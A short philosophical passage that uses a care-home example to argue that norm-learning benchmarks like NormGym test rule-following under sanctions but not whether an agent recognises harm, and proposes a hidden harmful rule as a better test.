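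A child who grows up among French speakers learns correct French by coming to speak as they do. If ethics worked the same way, a child who grew up among slave owners and came to share their views would have learned ethics correctly. For Railton's account to work, learners must pick up other things besides their community's verdicts, such as what hurts people and what is fair. Young children seem to notice both, but this is evidently not enough, because many have grown up to defend cruel customs.

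Suppose the staff of a care home routinely leave a difficult resident waiting for water and mock anyone who hurries to her. A new nurse who notices how her colleagues behave will soon learn to make the resident wait too. But the nurse can also see that the resident is thirsty, which gives her a reason to break the rule. An agent that learns only from sanctions has no such reason. In NormGym, the penalty for one breach equals the combined reward for both goals, so the newcomer can never gain by breaking a rule. Because the rules are silly, it has no moral reason to break them either.

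This design works for testing whether agents can learn a rule, but it does not test the ability that matters most in the care home. Researchers could add a hidden rule that visibly harms one of the other agents, and see whether the newcomer follows it, breaks it or asks about it. They would have to decide beforehand which response counts as success, and they could not get that answer from the community that enforces the rule.
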